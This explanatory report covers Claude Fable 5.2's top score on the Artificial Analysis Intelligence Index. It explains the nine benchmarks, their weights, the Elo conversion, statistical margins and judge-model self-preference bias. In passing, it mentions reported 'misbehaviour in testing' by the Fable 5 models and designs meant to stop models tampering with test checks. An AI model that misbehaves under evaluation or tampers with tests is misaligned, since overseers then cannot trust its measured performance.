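# Claude Fable 5.2 and its first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

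## The model, the testing company and the November 2026 result

Claude Fable 5.2 is a large language model (a program that reads and writes text and computer code) that the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, gave it a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, the highest score among the 74 models compared. The version of the index used for this result, v5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, on a scale of 0 to 100. The median score among comparable models was 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The model's named users include the trading firm Jump Trading, the hedge fund Balyasny and the software company Box.

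### One model under two names

Anthropic released two products that day, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to all users, as the company explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos lacks those protections, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. They apply through one of two verification programmes, one for cyber work and one for the life sciences.

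In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It thought the model too disruptive for general release under any safeguards that existed at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public alongside Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two as identical apart from the limits on what Fable's users can do. Gangwar mentions two problems since then: government directives that forced Anthropic to pull the models, and misbehaviour in testing. Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later.

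Anthropic presents the new version as a tool for the hardest technical work. The company reports that, before release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The model accepts text and images, and returns text up to 30% faster than version 5.1.

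Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text that is typically a short word or part of a longer one. The list price for both Fable and Mythos is $8 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Fable can take into account at most a million tokens at once, which Artificial Analysis equates with about 1,500 A4 pages. At list price, a page of input therefore costs roughly half a cent and a page of output a little under three cents. The reasoning the model writes before answering also counts as output, so a short reply to a hard question can still be expensive.

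These prices are a fifth lower than version 5.1's prices of $10 and $50, as Jones (2026) noted in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. They are still four times the median for comparable models, which is $2 for input and $10 for output. The comparison is fairly loose, because Artificial Analysis groups a proprietary model with others in its price band, and Fable's band includes everything above $1 per million tokens, on a blend of three parts input to one part output. Fable costs $16 on that blend. Customers can also buy a fast mode, which produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double both prices.

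Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the starting point for most work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released on 22 September, matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the company's guidance in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), developers should start most tasks on Opus 5.5 at medium reasoning, move down to the smaller Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 for everyday or high-volume jobs such as sorting messages, and move up to the top-ranked Fable 5.2 only for the hardest projects in coding, finance and the sciences.

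### The terms of the tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare models on the same work. GDP.pdf, one of the nine benchmarks in the index, has 100 tasks about long professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, testers give each task to a model five times, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion on that task's marking list.

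Other benchmarks in the index consist of agentic tasks, which take many steps and require tools such as a terminal, files or business applications. In AutomationBench-AA, for instance, the model works in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other office software, and has up to 50 turns to find and call the right functions. A program then checks the final state of the applications to see how many of the required changes the model made and whether it disturbed anything it should have left alone. If it did, it scores zero on the task, even if it made all the required changes.

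The effort level is a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it answers. Fable's settings run from low through medium, high and xhigh to max, and the score of 65 comes from max. The range is wide. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 at all five settings, the model produced 13.1 million tokens of output at low effort and 143.7 million at max, about eleven times as many, and its score rose from 58 to 66. (Those scores come from an earlier version of the index, with different tests in it.)

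A higher effort setting does not always improve results. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at xhigh effort for $14.19 per task but only 45.7% at max for $44.70, according to published figures collected in Aleinikov's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, advises developers looking for the right setting to start at high rather than max.

When a request trips Fable's safeguards, for example because it appears to seek help with a dangerous pathogen, fallback sends it to another Claude model to answer. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions with Fable 5 ran without any rerouting, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Most testers reached Fable 5 through the API, which lets one piece of software call another, and there a flagged request produced a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also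 from DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers could then count the task as a failure or switch on fallback and let Claude Opus 4.8 try it. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's default fallback switched on, so the score of 65 includes any answers the substitute model supplied.

### Artificial Analysis and its dealings with developers

AI developers' launch materials rely largely on tests that the developers ran or chose themselves. For example, the robotics result in Anthropic's announcement comes from a public benchmark that the company ran internally. Outside testers provide a second set of results, and Artificial Analysis has become one of the most widely cited.

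Artificial Analysis is a small firm. According to its profile on the jobs site Built In LA, it was founded in 2023 and has 47 employees. The founders are Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant who is chief executive, and George Cameron, also a former strategy consultant, who runs the product side. The firm has its headquarters in San Francisco and a second office in Melbourne. The investors it lists are mostly people from the technology industry, including Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora.

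Anyone can look up the headline rankings on the Artificial Analysis website, and the company earns its money from related products and services. It sells a Pro subscription at $417 a month per seat, which covers data exports, custom charts and industry reports, and an Enterprise version at negotiated prices for organisations with more than 150 staff. Larger clients can also buy workshops, strategy advice and custom tests of models or hardware. More importantly for this report, the company's page for enterprise customers invites AI developers who want "private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch.

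Artificial Analysis says thousands of businesses consult its site every day when choosing which AI products to use. It lists the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the OECD, JPMorgan, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* among those that have publicly cited its work, along with AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A first place therefore has commercial value for a developer, and speed matters to both sides. Artificial Analysis aims to publish results for leading models within 24 hours of their release, which is far easier if the developer provides the model beforehand.

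Anthropic has repeatedly had Artificial Analysis test its models before release. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published its result the same day and stated that it had "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation". In a second post that day, Artificial Analysis (2026) specified that Anthropic had shared access before the public release so that the testers could run their benchmark of realistic office tasks. Artificial Analysis made similar statements in *Opus 5* (2026), about the model Anthropic released in July, and in its 1 September report on Fable 5.1.

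It is less clear whether Artificial Analysis had early access to Fable 5.2. The summary it published with the score gives the settings, price and ranking, but not when the testers received the model or from whom. Three acknowledged cases of early access since June, including one for the model's immediate predecessor, make it likely but do not establish it.

When a developer gives it early access to a model, Artificial Analysis chooses, runs and marks the tests itself, and it commits to evaluating every model under identical conditions. It also states, "Providers cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing on the website." A developer can still buy other services, such as the launch support offered to AI labs, and the report on Fable 5.1 does not mention whether Anthropic paid for the help it received. Even without a fee, a developer can withdraw early access, so a testing company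 that promises results within a day has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms that grant it. Nothing public suggests that this has affected a score, but the two companies do have dealings with each other, and "independent" should be read with that in mind.

Some evidence suggests that the relationship has not made Artificial Analysis reluctant to publish unwelcome findings. In September, it announced Fable 5.1's first place and reported in the same headline that the model cost 20% more per task than the previous version, despite a price cut. It published Fable 5.2's score of 65 alongside a cost-per-task ranking in which the model came last of 73.

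Artificial Analysis publishes many of its prompts and marking rules, along with Stirrup, the software in which it runs several of its agentic tests, so anyone with an Anthropic account and enough money can repeat the tests whose tasks are public. Outsiders cannot repeat AutomationBench-AA, because the company keeps the test's 657 tasks private.

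## How nine tests become one score

To calculate the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis sorts its nine tests into four categories, works out a score from 0 to 100 in each, and gives every category a quarter of the total:

Index = 0.25 × Knowledge Work + 0.25 × Coding + 0.25 × Science + 0.25 × General

The tests inside a category do not count equally. In Coding, for example, FrontierCode 2.0 supplies 60% of the category score and Terminal-Bench 4.0 the other 40%, which comes to 15% and 10% of the whole index. These are the weights in v5.0.1, as shares of the whole index:

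| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
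| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

A test's weight doesn't depend on how many questions it has. The 40 physics problems in CritPt count for as much as the 1,000 exam questions in HLE-Diamond, so each CritPt problem is worth 0.25 index points and each HLE-Diamond question is worth 0.01.

Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language models and their designs lists category scores next to the official totals. Under v5.0, which used the same weights, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General on 2 November. These average 26.05, and the official total was 26.0.

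### Turning an Elo rating into index points

Most of the tests produce a percentage, which can go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase, a test built around long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often each will win. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons.

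The AA-Briefcase rating combines three assessments by judge models, which are language models that grade other models' work. The judges compare two submissions for the same task and choose the one with the better analysis and, separately, the one with the better presentation. They also check each submission against a list of pass/fail criteria, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo using artificial matches between models. It then fits the ratings with a statistical model that allows for judges sometimes preferring the weaker submission.

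The three parts can rank models differently. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the test in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating, but Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation.

To put the combined rating on the same footing as the other tests, Artificial Analysis uses this formula:

AA-Briefcase score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1, so a rating of 500 or less scores 0 and a rating of 2,500 or more scores 1. The reference point is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Its rating is fixed at 1,000, which gives it a score of 0.25, or 25 out of 100.

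A gain of 200 Elo points raises the AA-Briefcase score by 10 points out of 100. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so this adds 1.5 points to the index. A gain of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode, which has the same weight, also adds 1.5 points.

The number of index points each Elo point adds depends on the 2,000 in the formula as much as on the 15% weight. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same 200 Elo points would add 3 index points, and office work would have twice the influence on the ranking with the same official weight. The company says it may adjust these parameters as models improve.

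An Elo rating is also relative, so it can change when new opponents arrive, even if the model has not changed. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model, but the rating on the public leaderboard can keep changing. As Raschka points out, a total recomputed from the current leaderboard may differ slightly from the official one.

### Scoring knowledge and guesswork separately

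AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions that the model may decline to answer. It counts toward the index twice, as accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly, weighted at 10%) and as one minus the hallucination rate (weighted at 5%).

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by all the questions it didn't get right, including those it answered partially or declined. A model can therefore have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. On the original version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini got about 40 wrong and gave a partial answer or none to 6, while Claude got about 33 wrong and gave a partial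 answer or none to 24.

If accuracy were the only measure, a model would always do better by guessing, but the second component penalizes wrong guesses. For example, if a model answers half the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, attempting one more doubtful question raises its expected index score under the v5.0.1 weights only if its chance of being right is more than about two in three.

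### A full calculation

The two models below are invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. They differ on three tests. Model B is 200 Elo points better than Model A at office projects, 10 percentage points worse on FrontierCode and 5 percentage points worse on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Component | Weight | Model A's score | Index points | Model B's score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
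| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 60 (Elo 1,700) | 9.0 | 70 (Elo 1,900) | 10.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 3.0 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 40 | 2.0 | 40 | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 70 | 7.0 | 65 | 6.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 60 | 9.0 | 60 | 9.0 |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 10% | 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 60 | 6.0 | 60 | 6.0 |
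| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 5% | 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 3.0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **56.5** | | **56.0** |

Model A ranks first by half a point. Its deficit on AA-Briefcase and its advantage on FrontierCode are each worth 1.5 points and cancel out, so the order depends on Terminal-Bench 4.0. That test has 66 tasks, so a gap of 5 percentage points is about three tasks.

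### How far chance could move the score

A score depends partly on which tasks the test includes. With a different set of 40 physics problems, equally hard on average, the same model would probably get a slightly different result. This uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error. An estimate falls within one standard error of the true value about two times in three, and within two about 19 times in 20.

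Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.2's score as 65, without a margin of error, but the public task counts allow a rough estimate, which is not the company's own. Suppose that a model passes about half the tasks, the tasks are independent, and repeated attempts at a task add no information. The standard error on a test of n tasks is then 50/√n percentage points, and multiplying that error by the test's weight gives its effect on the index.

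| Test | Standard error on the test (percentage points) | Effect on the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| GDP.pdf | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1.6 | 0.16 |

AutomationBench-AA and the two AA-Omniscience components add less than 0.1 each. Because independent errors partly cancel, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.5 index points. The first four tests in the table, which have between 40 and 132 tasks each, account for 95% of the variance. On these assumptions, a score of 65 has a 95% margin of roughly 3 points either way, not counting any error in AA-Briefcase.

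The assumptions tend to overstate the uncertainty. Uncertainty is greatest at a pass rate of 50%, and some of the tests have lower pass rates. Terminal-Bench reported a best result of 30.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science at its launch, and at that rate the standard error falls from 6.0 to 5.5 percentage points. FrontierCode also gives partial credit, which usually reduces the spread of task scores.

Repeats matter more. If a model always passes certain tasks and always fails the others, running them again adds no information, and the standard error stays at 1.5. If every attempt at every task were instead a coin toss, averaging the three or five attempts would reduce the standard error to about 0.85. Real models fall between these two cases.

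AA-Briefcase needs separate treatment because its result is an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis does publish margins for some of its other Elo tests, including 18 to 24 points either way for several leading models on one leaderboard. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 1,271 on AA-3D, where models build interactive 3D scenes, with a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297. A margin of 25 Elo points on AA-Briefcase would move the index by only about 0.2.

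The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from just four business scenarios, and the tasks within a scenario share files and background. A model that happens to suit one scenario could gain on many tasks at once, so the 91 tasks provide less independent evidence than 91 unrelated tasks would.

#### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A ranking depends on the gap between two models' scores, so the uncertainty in that gap matters most. If the two models had taken separate tests, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.1 points. Because every model in the index faces the same tasks, the actual standard error should be smaller. An unusually hard set of physics problems lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

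Suppose two models each attempt 70 tasks once. Both pass the same 30 and fail another 30. Of the remaining 10, the first model alone passes seven and the second alone passes three. The first model therefore leads by four tasks, or 5.7 percentage points. If the results are treated as two separate tests, the lead's standard error is 8.4 points. Comparing the models task by task reduces it to 4.5 points, because only the 10 tasks on which their results differ are evidence of which is better. A lead of 5.7 points with a standard error of 4.5 could easily be luck.

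Using the same tasks for two models reduces the error in the gap between their scores, and it does so more when the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. The standard error of the gap in the index would be about 1.5 points if their results had a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.0 if the correlation were 0.8. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, while a four-point lead would be hard to attribute to the choice of tasks. Fable 5.2's 25-point lead over the median of comparable models is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

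Artificial Analysis considers such margins when discussing individual Elo tests. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of realistic office tasks, Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 1,853 to 1,824 in September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the two confidence intervals overlapped. The same information would be useful next to the headline index.

Marking errors are a separate problem, and adding more tasks does not remove them. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its judge models and updated one test. Scores rose slightly, but the rankings stayed largely the same. In November, the company moved from v5.0 to v5.0.1 by making the grading for CritPt more robust, then regraded every model on that test. There is already a v5.0.2. Artificial Analysis also now lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated answer-checking programs.

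### The choice of weights

Artificial Analysis weights the four categories equally, which is a judgement about what matters. In June it gave agentic tasks 34% of the index and general knowledge 18%, then returned to equal weights in October.

Modest changes to the weights can reorder models with close scores. In the invented example, Model A leads Model B by 56.5 to 56.0. If five percentage points of weight move from FrontierCode to AA-Briefcase, so that they count for 10% and 20%, Model B leads by 57.5 to 57.0. A shift of this size is realistic, since Artificial Analysis cut the weight of GDP.pdf from 10% to 5% in October.

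The AA-Omniscience results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect with real models. Under the current weights, Gemini would get 5.4 index points for accuracy and 0.6 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 6.0. Claude would get 4.3 and 2.1, a total of 6.4. If accuracy had the full 15%, Gemini would lead by 8.1 to about 6.5. That change in weights shifts the gap between them by around two points, while their overall scores on version 4.0 of the index were only one point apart, at 48 for Gemini and 49 for Claude. How much accuracy matters relative to avoiding hallucination depends on what someone needs the model for.

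Artificial Analysis calls the index a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric in existence today." It offers no test of that claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. But averaging is statistically reasonable, because the combined score is much less noisy than the results of the smaller tests. The rough standard error is 1.5 points for the index, compared with 7.9 for CritPt alone.

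An average is also harder to game than a single test. A developer who inflated a model's FrontierCode score by 10 percentage points would raise its index score by only 1.5 points. When it announced version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was giving more weight to private test sets, whose tasks or answers stay unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience as having private data. Together, these four tests make up half the index.

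The company also says that the index may not apply directly to every use and that it consists mainly of English text, although some tests include images for models that accept them. The company measures visual reasoning, speech and performance in other languages separately. Raschka adds that the cause of a gap between two scores cannot be determined from the scores alone, because training data, tool use and reasoning settings all affect the result along with a model's design. He treats the index as a broad check and uses the category scores to compare strengths. Category scores are useful because a total can hide large differences. Mistral Large 4 scored about three times as high in office work as in science.

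Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for individual professions and fields. It sets their weights by how often each ability appears in real tasks in the field, which is a clearer basis than the main index's equal quarters. In the Finance & Accounting Index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its share of the main index, and business questions from AA-Omniscience count for another 25%.

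Results from July suggest that a clear leader can stay first under this kind of reweighting while the models below it change places. Claude Fable 5 came first in all six industry indexes covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Below it, the order of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 changed from one index to another.

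Fable 5.2's lead over the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 may depend more on the weights. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5.5 is still ahead on AA-Briefcase, so moving weight to that test from one where Fable 5.2 is ahead would narrow the gap.

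## The nine tests and how Fable 5.2 did on them

Fable 5.2 came first on five of the nine tests and was strongest in scientific reasoning, knowledge and coding, according to *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr. Overall, it finished six points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and five ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The article does not list office work, which makes up a quarter of the index, among the model's strengths.

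The written summary Artificial Analysis published with the score gives the total of 65 but not the nine results behind it. Two other sources give some of the missing information. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the main figures from Anthropic's launch comparison of the new models with their rivals. Artificial Analysis (2026) named the leader on every test when it introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, thirteen days before Fable 5.2 came out.

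| Test | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Best OpenAI model | Best Google model | Leader on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,785† | – | 1,800† | – | – | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | – | – | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | – | – | – | – | – | Muse Wonder Full (Meta), 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1%† at xhigh, 45.7%† at max | – | 46% | GPT-6 Astra, 42% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 41.1%† | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
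| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | – | – | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | 59% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | – | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | – | – | 61% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | – | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience (net score) | – | – | 48 | – | – | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | – | 60% | 68% | GPT-6 Astra, 64% | – | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

A dagger marks a figure Anthropic published, and the rest are from Artificial Analysis. A dash means neither company gives a number in its written account. Even without a number, a model tested by that date can't have scored higher than the leader, so Opus 5.5, for example, had at most 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini 4 Carbon came out a day too late for the October figures.

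### Knowledge work

Industry experts wrote the four scenarios in AA-Briefcase. Each scenario runs over several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. The model has thousands of files to search, including Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts, market research and board papers. It must produce finished work, such as a memo, presentation or spreadsheet.

The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no internet access. It has one tool for running commands and code, another for viewing images, and up to 500 turns. Nobody answers questions, so it has to make its own assumptions and record them when it submits. It can also give up on a task it considers impossible.

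Each task is a separate run. The model never sees what it submitted for earlier weeks, and when a task builds on earlier work, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same reference files. This makes the marking fairer because an early mistake doesn't ruin later tasks. However, the test doesn't measure whether a model can keep a project coherent over several weeks of its own decisions, which is much of what makes such projects hard.

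Anthropic's launch comparison confirms Mowshowitz's report that Opus 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.2 on this test, by 1,800 to 1,785. But a 15-point Elo lead means that Opus 5.5 should win only about 52% of head-to-head comparisons, and it lowers Fable 5.2's index score by only 0.1 points. If the margin of error is similar to those on Artificial Analysis's other Elo leaderboards, the two models are effectively tied. Sonnet 5.5, which is smaller than either of them, scored 1,812 in October. These results don't suggest that paying for Fable 5.2 gets you better office work.

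Franzen adds that Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5 does. The combined rating also reflects the judges' preferences on analysis and presentation, so Opus 5.5 must be ahead on at least one of those. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 also leads on GDPval-AA, a test outside the index that likewise uses a model to judge finished work. Perhaps Fable 5.2's work is more accurate but less polished, or perhaps the judges prefer Opus 5.5's style.

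The rating is also evidence that Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.2 before its release. The AA-Briefcase tasks are private, yet Anthropic included a rating in its launch-day comparison. Artificial Analysis must have either run the test in advance or given Anthropic the means to run it, and the first is much more likely.

#### Claude models as judges

Some of the judges on AA-Briefcase are Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview check the pass/fail requirements, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare submissions on analysis and presentation. If judges favour models from their own developer, Claude models' ratings could be too high.

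There is some evidence that judges do this. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared the ratings of nine judge models with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in the same family. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding with right or wrong answers. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was often justified, because those answers were more often correct. But the bias persisted when a judge's own answer was wrong, and it shrank when the judge reasoned at length first. Both studies tested models much older than the ones on these panels.

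Artificial Analysis says it uses judges from three developers to reduce this bias. But only one judge decides each verdict, and the company balances the assignments, so a Claude model alone decides about a third of the verdicts. The panel therefore reduces any bias but does not remove it.

A rough calculation, not the company's, shows how much favouritism could still affect the score. Suppose Fable 5.2 and another developer's model are equally good, the GPT and Gemini judges are neutral, and the Claude judge picks Fable 60% of the time. Fable then wins 53.3% of comparisons, which is worth about 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 points on the index. Even if the Claude judge picked Fable every time, the gain would be about 120 Elo points, or 0.9 on the index. Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by five points, so favouritism on this test cannot account for the lead.

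A general preference for Claude should cancel out in the comparison with Opus 5.5, since both are Claude models. But both Claude judges are Opus models, and they may prefer Opus 5.5's style. If they picked it over Fable 5.2 about 56% of the time for style alone, and the other judges were neutral, that would account for the whole 15-point gap. A slight preference for Opus models could therefore decide which of the two is ahead, though the difference would be too small to matter to the index.

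Claude models judge only this test. OpenAI's models do all the model-based marking on FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index. A judge has less room for favouritism when it checks an answer against a known solution than when it picks the better of two presentations. Still, any bias these judges have would more likely help OpenAI's models than Fable 5.2.

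#### AutomationBench-AA

Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, created the original AutomationBench. The tasks in Artificial Analysis's version cover finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. A model that makes four of five required changes scores 80% on the task, as long as it disturbs nothing else. Because of this partial credit, Gemini 4 Argon's score of 78% does not mean it finished 78% of the tasks.

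Anthropic's launch comparison includes a business automation test on which Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. Those scores are probably not on the same scale as AutomationBench-AA's, because Carbon is the stronger of Google's two models overall and would be unlikely to score 24 points less than Argon on the same test. But Google's models lead under both sets of rules, so AutomationBench-AA is probably one of the four tests that Fable 5.2 did not win.

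#### GDP.pdf

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, built GDP.pdf from professional documents in ten fields. The model gets the text of every page, and images of the pages if it can process images. It has to answer in a single turn without tools so, unlike in AA-Briefcase, it cannot use code to search the document or check its arithmetic.

The 100 tasks have 1,275 marking criteria, or about 13 each. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judges one criterion at a time and isn't told which model wrote the answer. It isn't given the source document either, so its marking depends on the criterion being right.

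The all-or-nothing marking makes the scores look very low. The leading model in October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, passed only 33% of its attempts, but if the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model could get that score while meeting about 92% of them. A score of 33% therefore doesn't mean that a model got two-thirds of the material wrong. The standard is sensible for work like contract review, where one wrong clause can make the whole thing useless.

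Surge AI's own scores cannot be compared with those in the index, because Surge sends the original PDF to the developer's document reader and uses a Google model as the judge. Neither the index summary nor Anthropic's launch comparison, as Franzen describes it, gives a GDP.pdf result for Fable 5.2.

### Coding

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode 2.0 with maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. The model receives a real project and has to make a change that a maintainer would merge. This is harder than writing code that runs, because maintainers also reject working changes that are badly designed or hard to maintain.

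Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 turns per attempt and sets a time limit. If time runs out, it grades the project as the model left it. Hidden tests check whether the code works, and GPT-6 Luna grades the work against a list of criteria. An attempt that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The other criteria determine how much credit the remaining attempts receive.

The launch coverage mostly quotes Fable 5.2's best result, 49.1%, and compares it with 45.5% for Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Fable 5.2 ran at xhigh effort and Carbon at medium, so some of the eight-point gap between them may come from how long each model spent reasoning.

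Fable 5.2's index score comes from running it at max effort, where its FrontierCode result falls to 45.7%, almost the same as Opus 5.5's. Artificial Analysis ran the test in its own software and may have gotten a different score, but its October results for Opus 5.5 (46%) and Astra (42%) are within a point of Anthropic's (45.5% and 42.8%). So Fable 5.2 probably gained very little over Opus 5.5 from FrontierCode in the index, even though it has the highest published score on the test.

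Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers a wider range of technical work, including system administration, data processing, security and training AI models. Researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute developed it with open-source contributors. The model types commands, taking up to 500 steps per task. Automatic tests then check the result, and the model must pass all of them. The tests run in a separate environment that the model cannot reach, so it cannot tamper with them.

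Artificial Analysis runs this test in mini-swe-agent, a basic program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The program keeps the full record of the session visible to the model and never summarises it. Commercial coding tools often manage long sessions more actively, so a model may do better or worse in them than on this test.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October with 67%. Surprisingly, it scored only 46 on the index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5, so a model can evidently be the best at this kind of work without being near the top overall. Fable 5.2 would have needed more than 67% to take first place from Kimi, but the published summaries don't include its score or rank on the test.

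### Science

In Terminal-Bench-Science, the model again works through a terminal and must pass every test, but the tasks come from scientific research. Scientists contributed 70 tasks based on their own work, and experts reviewed each one. Nineteen are from the life sciences, 17 from the physical sciences, 17 from the mathematical sciences, nine from engineering and eight from the earth sciences.

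The model has up to 1,000 steps, twice as many as in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the software cuts off any single command after 30 seconds. A simulation that takes an hour has to run in the background while the model checks on it. This is reasonable to test, since scientists work that way too, but a model that understands the science could still lose marks for managing its background jobs badly.

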